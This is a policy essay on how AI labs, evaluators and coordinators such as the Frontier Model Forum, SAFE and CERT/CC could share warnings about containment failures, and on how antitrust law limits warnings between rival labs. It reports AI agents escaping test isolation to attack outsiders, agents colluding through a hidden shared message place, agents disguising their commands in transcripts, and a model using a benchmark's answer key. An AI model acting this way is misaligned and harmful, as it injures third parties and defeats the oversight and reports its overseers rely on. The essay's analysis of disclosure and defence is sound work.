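Suppose a bank discovers that someone broke in through its copy of ParcelBox. It sends its ISAC the network addresses the attacker used, the files the attacker left behind and the time of the attack. Analysts at the ISAC remove the bank's name, compare the report with others and work out what members should look for. They send the other members a notice with a Traffic Light Protocol label. If a second bank finds the same traces, it tells the ISAC, and the analysts can connect the two attacks without telling either bank who the other is.

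Unlike CERT/CC, an ISAC mostly serves organisations that use software. The AI labs were users of Artifactory, but nobody had the job of warning them as a group.

One existing ISAC told its members about the Hugging Face breach. OT-ISAC, which serves operators of industrial equipment, published *OpenAI Model Evaluation Leads to Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) on 24 July, three days after OpenAI's statement. Its analysts rated the notice as informational and found no confirmed relevance to industrial systems. They said it applied only to some members, such as those with a connection to Hugging Face. ISACs routinely issue such notices, which save each member from deciding alone whether the news matters. A similar centre for AI labs could have told its members the same day to check their package proxies.

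The White House's AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) in July 2025, but mainly to share information about AI-related threats across critical infrastructure. No public account of the summer's incidents mentions such a body.

An ISAC for labs would also find it harder to hide who sent a report. Removing the sender's name works well in finance, where there are thousands of firms. In a group of six labs, each recipient can rule itself out, which leaves five candidates, and a detail about the model or the contractor could easily identify the sender.

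### Do members contribute?

Members of any sharing body may read everything and send nothing. Suppose a lab loses 3 units, in staff time and embarrassment, by sending a warning that saves each of the other five labs 1 unit. The group as a whole gains 2 units, but the sender only loses. In 2003, Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn of the University of Maryland used a more careful economic model to reach a similar conclusion, that without extra incentives each firm in a sharing group would try to free-ride on the others.

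There is little public evidence on how much ISAC members contribute, since the centres keep submissions confidential. A related US government scheme, CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing, depended on very few of its many participants. The scheme lets organisations exchange technical signs of attacks. In 2024 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported that the number of indicators shared had fallen by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022, partly because one large contributor had stopped sending them.

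Free-riding may be less of a problem among six labs, because each can notice if another never sends anything and hold back in return. But this works only if they know who sent what, so anonymous reports would protect free-riders as well as contributors. Labs also have reasons to stay silent besides free-riding. The Frontier Model Forum warns in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that sharing loses its value quickly if participants fear penalties, legal liability or a competitive disadvantage.

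### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Forum started in July 2023 with a mandate to set up secure ways of sharing safety information. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they all signed a voluntary agreement, which the Forum described in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It covers three kinds of information:

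- **Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws** that may compromise the safety, security or intended functionality of advanced AI models. The examples include *jailbreaks*, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards, and the poisoning of training data.
- **Threats** of unauthorised access to models or manipulation of them, such as information about likely attackers.
- **Capabilities of concern**, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The examples include weapons development, offensive cyber attacks and model autonomy.

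The agreement also limits what recipients may do with the information. The Forum lists nine permitted uses, including safety evaluations, incident response plans and finding security gaps in a member's own systems. A lab could therefore use a warning about test machines to check its own, if another member was allowed to send it.

The Forum says its legal and technical safeguards keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with competition law, but it doesn't explain publicly how they work. Outsiders can't tell, for example, whether members can report anonymously or how long a report takes to reach other members.

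Before the agreement, the Frontier Model Forum had arranged for researchers at other member companies to hear about some findings before publication, including several jailbreaks that Anthropic had found. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* (February 2026) reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and had used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve both harmless and harmful purposes.

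The Forum says this sharing has made members' models and systems safer, which is plausible. But it doesn't say how many reports members have shared or when, and it gives no example of a fault that one member fixed because another had reported it. It is therefore unclear whether all six companies contribute regularly or two of them provide most of the reports.

The channel is best known for its use against model copying. *Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. It has many legitimate uses, but AI companies complain that rivals do it on a large scale in violation of their terms of service. According to a summary of The Australian Financial Review's *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Collaborate to Combat Chinese AI Model Theft* (2026), the three companies use the Forum to help detect this kind of distillation. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026),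 the Forum's director told a congressional subcommittee in June that clearer guidance on what competition and export law allow would be especially valuable for this problem.

Competing labs will share information about model copying because it threatens all of them, but they have much less reason to share information about containment failures. A lab whose model has been copied is the victim, and it gains if its rivals help catch the culprit. Reporting a containment failure means admitting its own mistake, mostly for the benefit of others.

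### Would a fault in a test environment qualify?

The agreement itself doesn't seem to be public, so the table relies on the Forum's descriptions of the three categories.

| What a lab might report | Closest category | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 attacking strangers during a test | Capabilities of concern | Well, since the Forum's examples include cyber attacks and model autonomy |
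| The flaws in Artifactory | Vulnerabilities | Poorly, because they were in ordinary commercial software |
| The open internet connection on Irregular's machines | Vulnerabilities | Poorly, because the fault was in a contractor's network |
| Impossible tasks in ExploitGym | Vulnerabilities | Uncertain, because the flaw is in a benchmark but may provoke unsafe behaviour |

The threats category doesn't help, because it covers people attacking models, and in these cases the models did the attacking.

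The Forum describes the agreement as covering matters *unique* to advanced AI, and wrong network settings, such as Irregular's open connection, are not. A lawyer could probably still fit the connection into the vulnerabilities category by arguing that an unsafe test machine compromises the safety of the model running on it. But a lab employee who discovers such a fault is unlikely to rely on that argument without first asking the legal department, which could delay disclosure by a weekend if the discovery comes late on a Friday.

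The Forum's definition of sharing is a further obstacle. Its brief of 12 May 2026 distinguishes three activities. Information sharing is continuous and meant to anticipate future risks, incident reporting is formal notice to an authority, and incident response is the work of containing an incident, done mostly by the developer's own teams. An urgent message telling competitors to check their machines doesn't fit comfortably into any of these. The Forum does say that voluntary sharing is usually the better channel for near misses. Two weeks after the brief was published, OpenAI's agents first reached the internet through Artifactory, which was the kind of event the brief was meant to cover.

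In November the Forum proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). The scale is modelled on the CVSS scores for software flaws and measures how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. It will help members compare the jailbreak reports they already share, but it doesn't cover a model that gets out of its test environment.

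### Did the Forum carry a warning in July?

No public record shows that the Frontier Model Forum passed on a warning about any of the July incidents. Its *Publications* lists a 31 July brief on AI agents and biological tools, but nothing on the Hugging Face breach or Irregular. This is weak evidence that no warning was sent, because warnings sent through a confidential channel are not supposed to be public.

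OpenAI heard about the fault at Irregular from the contractor, five days after Anthropic had found it, although both labs were members of the Forum. If Anthropic had sent a warning through the Forum on 24 July that named Irregular, OpenAI would presumably have started looking earlier. Anthropic may have sent a vaguer warning that didn't lead anyone to the fault.

Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were publicly demanding more details from OpenAI about the breach. Those executives may have worked for companies outside the Forum, so their complaint doesn't show that the private channel carried no information, but it does show that the channel left many people out.

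If the members didn't use this channel, that is a pity, because one message from Anthropic could have reached OpenAI, Google and Meta at once, without Anthropic having to find out which of them were Irregular's clients.

### Who is outside the Forum

The agreement allows sharing only among the six members, which excludes most of the organisations that ran the faulty tests. Irregular, UK AISI, Frontier Security and Trajectory Labs are not members. Trajectory Labs was involved in the evaluation whose agents probed Epoch AI's website in October. Only Irregular could close the connection on its machines, so any warning through the Forum would have needed a second message to the contractor.

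The Forum plans to share information more widely, but evaluators don't seem to be next. In its February update, it said it intended to try sharing with non-members, "starting with other frontier AI companies", and in May it added that it was exploring sharing with governments. The first plan could benefit companies such as xAI, and the second perhaps UK AISI, but neither mentions commercial testers, where one mistake can affect several labs.

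UK AISI currently shares its lessons by publishing them. In October it described the changes to its own test environment, saying it hoped they would help others doing similar work. Publication reaches everyone, including small evaluators that would not be invited to a private group. But AISI published the description two months after announcing the changes, so this method is useful for spreading good practice but too slow for warnings.

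Chinese labs are the hardest to include. The Forum's members use the channel to catch companies copying their models, and they suspect Chinese companies in particular, so they are unlikely to invite those companies to join. Yet Chinese models are also tested with Western software, as when the American firm Frontier Security used British software to evaluate Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. If an American lab found a fault in that software, Moonshot would have as much reason to know as anyone, but it would probably have to hear from the evaluator or read a public notice.

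### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The Open Secure AI Alliance published draft guidelines for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) on 4 August, a week after the alliance formed, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Unlike the Forum's agreement, the draft is specifically about incidents and near misses.

SAFE would also include many more kinds of organisation. Axios lists AI developers, companies that deploy models, cloud and tool providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure. JFrog, Modal and Irregular all seem to qualify. Hugging Face helped to lead the drafting, which is welcome because organisations affected by incidents seldom get to design the rules for reporting them.

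SAFE reviews would cover the model and everything around it, including tools, monitoring, human operators and suppliers, so Irregular's open connection would be an ordinary case. The Linux Foundation says SAFE could then publish tests, detection rules and recommended settings that any organisation could use. After the July incidents, for example, SAFE might have published a test of whether a supposedly isolated machine can reach the internet.

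Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the SAFE initiative is needed because existing disclosure schemes don't suit AI agents. He expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, since an agent that tries to cross a boundary and fails never makes the news (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*).

The draft also sets time limits, such as 72 hours for members to notify customers, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Anthropic told Irregular on the third day and Irregular told OpenAI two days later, so two companies could each meet a 72-hour limit while the warning took most of a week to arrive. The limit would work better if it ran from the first discovery by anyone in the chain. The definition of a customer also matters, because Hugging Face's stolen credentials had nothing to do with whether it bought anything from OpenAI.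 The draft also includes a separate promise of timely notice to affected organisations.

SAFE's main weakness is that it doesn't exist yet. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still presented SAFE as a request for comments in September, and there is no public sign that it has handled a report since. The five organisations that led the drafting did not include any of the labs whose agents broke into other companies.

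Those labs may also doubt that the alliance is neutral. Nvidia started the alliance, which campaigns for open models, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic make most of their money from closed ones. The draft says that no single vendor should control SAFE's findings and that the rules should treat open and closed systems alike. According to Techzine, Nvidia has since stepped back so that the Linux Foundation can host the alliance neutrally. That should help, but a closed lab still has to be willing to report its worst failures fully to a group that argues against its business model.

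### The Paris Call and an earlier proposal

On 9 November, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising to share alerts about serious incidents with each other. Google and Meta did not sign. The Paris Call sets no deadlines, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). An alert sent only to the signatories would have missed two of the four labs in the Irregular case. The Paris Call is a useful public commitment, but someone still has to decide which incidents count as serious, who sends the alerts and who receives them.

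*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O’Brien, Ee and colleagues, June 2024), an older proposal, went further into those details. It adapted CVD to dangerous abilities in AI models. A finder, such as a lab or an independent researcher, would report an ability to a coordinator. The coordinator would pass the important reports to *defenders*, including government agencies, AI companies and providers of computing power. The aim was to give defenders as much time as possible to prepare for the ability before the public heard of it.

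In one example from O'Brien and colleagues' proposal, a lab finds before release that a model is good at cyber attacks, and the government and AI developers then use the model to strengthen critical infrastructure. Anthropic and OpenAI handled the cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026 in a similar way.

The plan is less suited to containment failures because it concerns what a model can do. The open connection at Irregular was dangerous because of a network setting, and would have been dangerous with any sufficiently capable model. O'Brien and colleagues suggested that some facts besides a model's abilities might be worth sharing, including its propensity to cause extreme harm. That would cover Mythos 5's behaviour at UK AISI, but probably not the machines it ran on.

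The proposal's more lasting contribution is the separate coordinator. A lab that finds a problem would not have to work out who else needs to know, and a defender would not have to belong to the same membership organisation as the lab. Under the proposal, Congress would put the coordinator inside the US government. The proposal also warned that vague definitions could lead companies afraid of liability to report too much and companies unsure of their legal protection to report too little.

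In August 2026, O'Brien returned to the subject with Covino and Mittelsteadt in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, which calls the incident the first publicly verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved outsider from start to finish on their own. Two years after the proposal, the labs still had no common coordinator to report the incident to.

### METR and Redwood as an unofficial channel

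Without a coordinator, other labs got some of the most useful information about the Hugging Face breach from outside reviewers. On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research examine how its agents had behaved. The reviewers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and published their findings on 26 August.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) had unusually good access for their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 unredacted transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had left for each other. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of computing credits supplied by OpenAI. They could not run the internal model behind most of the attack, and they had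 to ask OpenAI for data because they couldn't search its systems.

Their report contains several findings that another lab could use:

- About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other found a shared place to leave messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. A lab that checks each run separately could miss this kind of cooperation.
- At least 7 per cent of the transcripts contained commands that the agents had disguised. The cases the reviewers found were small experiments, but a lab searching its own old transcripts should know that they may not be entirely accurate.
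- An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs in ExploitGym are impossible to attack in the intended way. Every lab that uses the benchmark has this problem.

The review was also narrow. OpenAI and the reviewers agreed on seven questions covering 26 June to 13 July. The questions did not cover the earlier incidents during training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its plans to fix them, or whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. These omissions matter to other labs, which would like to know what went wrong with the controls as well as the agents' reasoning.

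OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the review's scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty and withheld some figures and details of how the internal model was trained. Wijk and colleagues also left out the names of outside services that nobody had yet publicly connected with the incident. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise, so the restrictions seem to have done little damage to the published account.

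The restrictions probably did more to slow it down. Even if the reviewers had learned at the end of July that agents were disguising commands, other labs would not have read about it until four weeks later. The published terms don't mention private warnings to competitors, and because OpenAI was entitled to remove anything non-public from the report, the reviewers were unlikely to have felt free to warn Anthropic directly.

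METR is also reviewing Anthropic's incidents and has at least discussed a review with UK AISI, so it may become the only outside organisation to have studied transcripts from all three. That could help it connect events that no single lab could connect, such as the reuse of the GitHub token in UK AISI's tests. But METR can publish such a connection only if the organisations' confidentiality terms allow it.

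Commercial advisers are in a similar position. OpenAI said in its update of 29 July that it had brought in CrowdStrike early to check its account of what the agents had done. CrowdStrike then helped to lead the drafting of SAFE, published six days after that update. It knew well why such a channel would be useful, but presumably couldn't tell its fellow drafters what it had seen at OpenAI.

Wijk and colleagues say they worried that a harsh report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. An organisation that needs an invitation for its next review isn't in a good position to publish a warning against a lab's wishes. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* says that investigations so far have been voluntary and that their limited scope left important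 questions unanswered.

### Which body could coordinate

A coordinator for containment failures would have to reach labs, contractors and public institutes within a day or so, accept reports about all kinds of fault, and be able to publish if a lab refused to act. The table shows how each candidate would have handled the fault at Irregular.

| Body | Whom could it have warned on 24 July? | Main obstacle |
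|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | OpenAI, Google and Meta, but not Irregular | Only members take part, and test environments fit its categories poorly |
| SAFE | Nobody, since it was still only an idea | It has no public record of handling cases, and the main labs may not trust it |
| Paris Call | Nobody, since it came in November | It has no published procedure, and Google and Meta didn't sign |
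| METR | Whichever labs it had contacts with | It depends on the labs' consent and confidentiality terms |
| CERT/CC | Any organisation it could identify | It is used to looking for software vendors, not for users or test operators |

CERT/CC is the best choice for now. It has handled confidential reports since 1988, doesn't depend on AI labs for invitations, and can publish when a company won't cooperate. It already accepts that disclosure can cover badly configured services as well as faulty products. It mainly lacks a list of the labs and evaluators that run dangerous tests, but there are probably far fewer of them than the 150 or so vendors it contacted about the DNS flaw in 2008. It could build the list in the same way, by asking organisations what kinds of tests they run without telling them about any particular fault.

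CERT/CC would still need help judging whether an agent's behaviour is likely to recur in another model, because its staff are experts in software flaws. METR or UK AISI could advise on such cases if their agreements allowed it. Some labs may also hesitate because CERT/CC works closely with the US government.

The Forum should keep its own channel, because it can reach the largest labs without waiting for a coordinator to study the case. It would only need to add test environments to the three categories and let members' contractors receive the warnings that concern them. With those changes in place, Anthropic could have sent one short notice to the Forum and CERT/CC on the evening of 24 July. The Forum would have passed it to the other five members, while CERT/CC contacted Irregular and began asking smaller evaluators whether their machines had the same fault.

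## Competition law and what rival labs may tell each other

If Anthropic had written directly to OpenAI, Google and Meta about the open connection at Irregular, it would have been sending a private message to its largest competitors. Competition law (antitrust law in the United States) limits what competitors may tell each other.

A lab can safely tell its rivals almost everything they need to check their own tests. The serious legal risk begins when the labs agree on what they will all do next.

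### When exchanging information breaks the law

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, as *per se* violations, which they condemn without examining their effects. They judge most other agreements, including most exchanges of information, under the *rule of reason*, which means weighing the harm to competition against any benefits to it.

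Companies can harm competition without agreeing on a price. Suppose Tarn Software and its only serious rival both charge $10 a month, and each is considering a cut to $8 for fear that the other will cut first. If they exchange price plans every month, each can see that the other isn't planning a cut, and both keep charging $10.

*United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969) concerned companies that made about 90 per cent of the cardboard boxes shipped from plants in the southeastern United States. They told each other, on request, the latest prices they had charged or quoted to particular customers. Although the companies had not agreed to keep to those prices, the Supreme Court found an antitrust violation because the exchange had tended to stabilise prices.

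In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a federal appeals court considered a claim that 14 oil and petrochemical companies had held down salaries by sharing detailed pay data. It let the case go ahead and discussed what makes such an exchange dangerous:

- **Concentration:** a few large companies can coordinate more easily than many small ones.
- **Age:** current data and future plans are more useful for coordination than old figures.
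- **Detail:** figures for one company or one job reveal more than averages do.
- **Secrecy:** if only the competitors see the data, their customers and employees can't use it to bargain.

All four factors count against a warning about a containment failure, because it is current, specific and private, and goes to few recipients. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) quotes a White House official, Ryan Baasch, who counted "at least five frontier AI labs" and saw no problem of concentration. Five is a small number by the standards of information-exchange cases, though it may be enough for lively competition.

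The warning is lawful because of its subject. The four factors help a court judge how easily companies could use information to coordinate prices, output or wages, and knowing about a wrong network setting would not help them do that. The risk comes from other details that a hurried author might add, such as what an unreleased model can do.

According to ProMarket, the US Justice Department takes the view that exchanging information can break the law even when it doesn't lead to explicit price-fixing. Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can recover three times their losses.

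### Article 101 and the Commission's guidelines

Labs that sell in the European Union must also comply with Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It prohibits anticompetitive agreements between companies and *concerted practices*, which are looser forms of coordination. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors explain how it applies the article to information exchange.

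The guidelines use much the same factors as the American courts, but are stricter in some respects. Some exchanges count as restrictions "by object", so the Commission doesn't have to prove that they had any effect. These include exchanges of information about future prices, production capacity, and future product characteristics that matter to consumers. The abilities of an unreleased model could well fall into the last group.

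A one-way message can also break competition law. If one lab emails its release plans to another, EU law presumes that the recipient takes them into account in its own decisions unless the recipient publicly distances itself or reports the message to the authorities. Sending the plans through a third party doesn't remove this legal risk, which matters for a contractor like Irregular that knows the plans of several rivals.

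Companies can defend an information exchange that restricts competition under Article 101(3) if it brings benefits that consumers share, is indispensable to those benefits and does not eliminate competition. A narrow technical warning shouldn't need that defence, because it contains nothing commercially sensitive. The EU has no general antitrust exemption for security information. Its main cybersecurity directive, NIS2, encourages companies to share such information in compliance with competition law.

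### The 2014 policy statement

In April 2014, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued a joint policy statement saying that antitrust should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, the agencies had found that some companies hesitated to share cyber threat information because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust.

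The agencies reasoned that such information is usually technical and very different from prices or business plans. For example, the digital fingerprint of a malicious file helps a competitor block the file but doesn't help it set a price. The same reasoning applies clearly to the Artifactory flaws and almost as clearly to Irregular's open connection. However, the statement only describes how two federal agencies intend to use their powers, so it doesn't stop a customer or a state attorney general from suing.

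General guidance on working with competitors is harder to find. The agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines in December 2024, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute criticizes them in *CEI Comments on Collaboration Guidelines Request for Information* for offering no replacement. They asked for public comments in February 2026. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the revision as still under way, and new guidelines do not seem to have appeared since. A lab's lawyer in December 2026 is therefore left with the court decisions and the 2014 statement, which the agencies don't appear to have withdrawn.

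### Is the 2015 Act still in force?

Congress gave companies firmer protection in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, often called CISA 2015 but separate from the agency with the same initials. Under the Act, private companies don't violate antitrust law when they exchange a *cyber threat indicator* or a *defensive measure* for cybersecurity purposes, or when they help each other prevent, investigate or mitigate a threat.

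The Act is in force in early December 2026, but it will expire on 11 December unless Congress renews it. Its recent history has been untidy:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The Act reached the end of its original ten years and expired |
| Late 2025 | Congress extended it to 30 January 2026 |
| 3 February 2026 | A spending law renewed it to 30 September 2026, with effect back to the original expiry |
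| September 2026 | Congress extended it again, to 11 December |

The law firm Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* notes that the February renewal left the Act's substance unchanged. Hardly anyone opposes the Act itself, but according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, wants any long renewal to include a provision against government pressure on social media companies. Starks (2026) reported on 2 November in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that the House version of the annual defence bill would renew the Act for ten years, but the Senate version would not.

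If the Act lapses, its terms will still protect exchanges made before the expiry date. A warning sent on 10 December would stay protected, but a rival lab's reply on 12 December might not be. Congress made the last long renewal retroactive and could do so again, but a cautious lawyer won't rely on that.

People in the industry disagree about how much the uncertainty matters. Denis Calderone of Suzu Labs said that some organisations had paused their sharing programmes entirely during the 2025 lapse (Alger (2026), in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended*). Michael Daniel, who runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change", though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged newcomers. That would be bad for the labs, because any channel they set up for sharing containment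 failures would be new.

The Act was in force throughout July, August and September 2026, so its expiry can't explain any of the summer's delays.

### Does the Act cover a harness fault or an agent's behaviour?

Congress wrote the 2015 Act with hackers in mind, so a lawyer has to check whether its definitions fit a lab's own agents. The Act defines a cyber threat indicator as information *necessary* to describe or identify things such as a security vulnerability, a method of defeating a security control, or the harm from an incident. It defines a security vulnerability as any attribute of hardware, software, a process or a procedure that could help someone defeat a security control.

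Irregular's open connection fits this definition better than most definitions in vulnerability disclosure. The Act doesn't require a product, a version number or a vendor, and the words "process" and "procedure" would cover a test set-up in which nobody checked the network. The isolated network was there to protect other people's computers by containing a model. That seems close enough to protecting a computer, though someone could object that the two are different.

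An agent's attack on an outsider is probably covered too. The Act's definition of a *cybersecurity threat* refers to an action that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security of an information system. It does not require that a human take the action or that anybody intend it. A description of the malicious files that Mythos 5 sent to strangers during UK AISI's test would have been a fairly ordinary threat indicator.

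The Act is a weaker fit for information about a model's general tendencies. A lawyer could argue that the rate at which Mythos 5 overstepped is an attribute of a threat, because it describes how likely the threat is. It is less clear that a rival needs to know how the model was trained or how it performs on other tasks. Kimi K3's use of a benchmark's answer key probably falls outside the Act, since the model didn't damage anyone's system.

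A defensive measure is any technique or procedure applied to an information system that detects, prevents or mitigates a threat or vulnerability. Searching network logs, closing a connection and cutting agents off from a package proxy all qualify. Clearer instructions for an agent might qualify, but a method for retraining a model probably would not.

Just Security says the Act doesn't cover current AI risks. Daniel thinks one could argue that its definitions cover "a lot of what we need for AI", though he would like Congress to update them. Daniel's view is more convincing for containment failures, most of which involve a break-in or a badly secured machine. Just Security's main example is the copying of models by foreign competitors, which fits the Act much less well because copying can consist of ordinary questions from accounts that break a lab's terms of service, and the Act excludes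 actions that only violate consumer terms.

The Act also has firm limits. It doesn't permit price-fixing, boycotts, exchanges of price or cost information, or exchanges about future competitive planning.

### A message to rivals about a shared contractor

Suppose Anthropic drafts a message to OpenAI, Google and Meta about Irregular on 24 July. The table sorts sentences an anxious employee might put in the first draft.

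| What the draft says | Risk | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Some of Irregular's isolated test machines could reach the internet | Low | This is a technical fact about a supplier's equipment |
| Search your network logs for public addresses and keep every transcript | Low | Each lab can do this alone, and it is a defensive measure under the 2015 Act |
| Ask Irregular to confirm that it has closed the connection | Low | Each lab is dealing with its own supplier |
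| The worst intrusion came from our unreleased model, which is now much better at this | Needs care | It reveals the abilities of a future product; "one of our agents" would do |
| We have more tests booked for next week | Needs care | Labs often test shortly before a release; the dates of the faulty runs are enough |
| We pay Irregular this much for each run | High | It is cost information, and no recipient needs it |
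| We should all stop using Irregular | High | It proposes a boycott by competitors |
| Let's all pause training until we understand this | High | It proposes a joint limit on output |
| We'll delay our next release if you delay yours | High | It is an offer to limit competition for customers |

Anthropic could delete the last six rows without making the warning any less useful. A recipient doesn't need the model's name or the price of a run to find out whether its own agents reached the internet.

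The last three sentences are dangerous because they propose agreements on conduct. Anthropic could have told the other labs that it had stopped its own cyber evaluations on 23 July. It made that decision alone, and the news would have helped them judge how serious the fault was. But if it had added that it would stay paused only while the others did the same, that would have been an offer. A court can infer an agreement from an exchange of emails and similar behaviour afterwards, even if nobody signs anything. The FTC can also act against an offer that nobody accepts.

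A good motive offers limited protection under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was harmful. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a panel of antitrust experts discussed a joint slowdown of AI, and one cited this case as a reason to doubt that safety benefits can offset harm to competition.

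Lawfare describes a coordinated pause in AI development as the most acute form of the antitrust problem, but most containment failures call for much less. At Irregular, the response required stopping the runs on the faulty machines, which the contractor could do itself without any agreement between labs.

The labs also have safer ways to deal with a contractor they no longer trust. Each lab can stop using the contractor on its own, or set conditions on the contractor's future access, as Anthropic has done. The labs could also help write a public security standard for evaluators, as long as each lab decides for itself whom to hire and any evaluator can try to meet the standard. Irregular would then have a way to win back its clients, which it would not have under a boycott.

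### A real barrier or an excuse?

Those who call antitrust a real barrier have some specific evidence. Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's director, testified in June that its members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to detect model copying, and had not discussed how to counter it. Just Security adds that employees of leading labs often say off the record that their lawyers' concerns are a central reason they don't collaborate more. It also quotes a 2024 analysis in which the Institute for Law & AI expected risk-averse legal teams to block most cooperation between ordinary employees.

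The International Center for Law & Economics notes that a joint safety evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 covered only publicly released models. It cites a suggestion that antitrust concerns may have kept unreleased models out, and says that Anthropic has asked for more clarity about the law. Felstead (2025) also argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter clearly beneficial cooperation.

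Some of this evidence comes from interested parties. The Just Security article discloses that its writers developed their own legislative proposal and advised the sponsors of the current bill. The lawyers' advice is private, so outsiders can't tell whether it was sound or just a convenient reason to do nothing.

The fear of lawsuits has some basis. On 15 September, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that the three rivals were working together on safety problems. Within a week, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) described a suit claiming that four companies had coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers. The suit concerns an alleged slowdown, not a security warning, but it may still make lawyers reluctant to approve any contact with a rival.

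Some officials with power over the outcome are sceptical of an antitrust exemption for AI labs. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a deliberate slowdown and an exemption that would let competitors coordinate it. A few days later, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulation and an antitrust exemption together, because regulation can keep new competitors out. Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the administration has been similarly dismissive.

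The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs have more room for joint safety work under existing law than the debate suggests.

The two sides are mostly arguing about different things. The sceptics object to letting rivals slow down together, while the best evidence that competition law is a barrier concerns joint action against model copying. Neither has much bearing on a short warning that a test machine can reach the internet.

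The events of the summer suggest that antitrust caused little of the delay. OpenAI, Google and Irregular each explained why they had waited or stayed silent, and none cited competition law, although it would have been a respectable excuse. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) also reported that the labs were already sharing information about model copying through the Forum by April.

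Antitrust may still help explain why the labs had no established way to warn each other directly. The Frontier Model Forum said in May that unclear rules about what companies may share can undermine sharing. An employee who expects a long legal review may never draft a warning, which would leave no record that one was considered.

### Ways to reduce the risk

The easiest remedy is to involve lawyers before an incident. A lab's lawyers could approve a standard form with fields for the fault, the dates, the checks and the fix, and none for model names or plans. Security staff could then send a completed form without further legal review unless they wanted to add something. They should also keep a copy of every message and pass nothing to the people who set prices or release dates. European lawyers already use groups separated in this way, called *clean teams*, when competitors have to exchange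 sensitive data.

This arrangement prevents careless mistakes but not lawsuits. Its main advantage is speed, because the slow work is done before there is a failure to disclose.

Another common precaution is to share only old or combined data. The American agencies once had a "safety zone" for surveys of prices and wages in healthcare, which required data more than three months old from at least five providers. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) asks them to restore it and to protect other exchanges of anonymous or delayed data. Such protection would suit a yearly count of escape attempts, but a warning about an open connection would be almost useless after three months.

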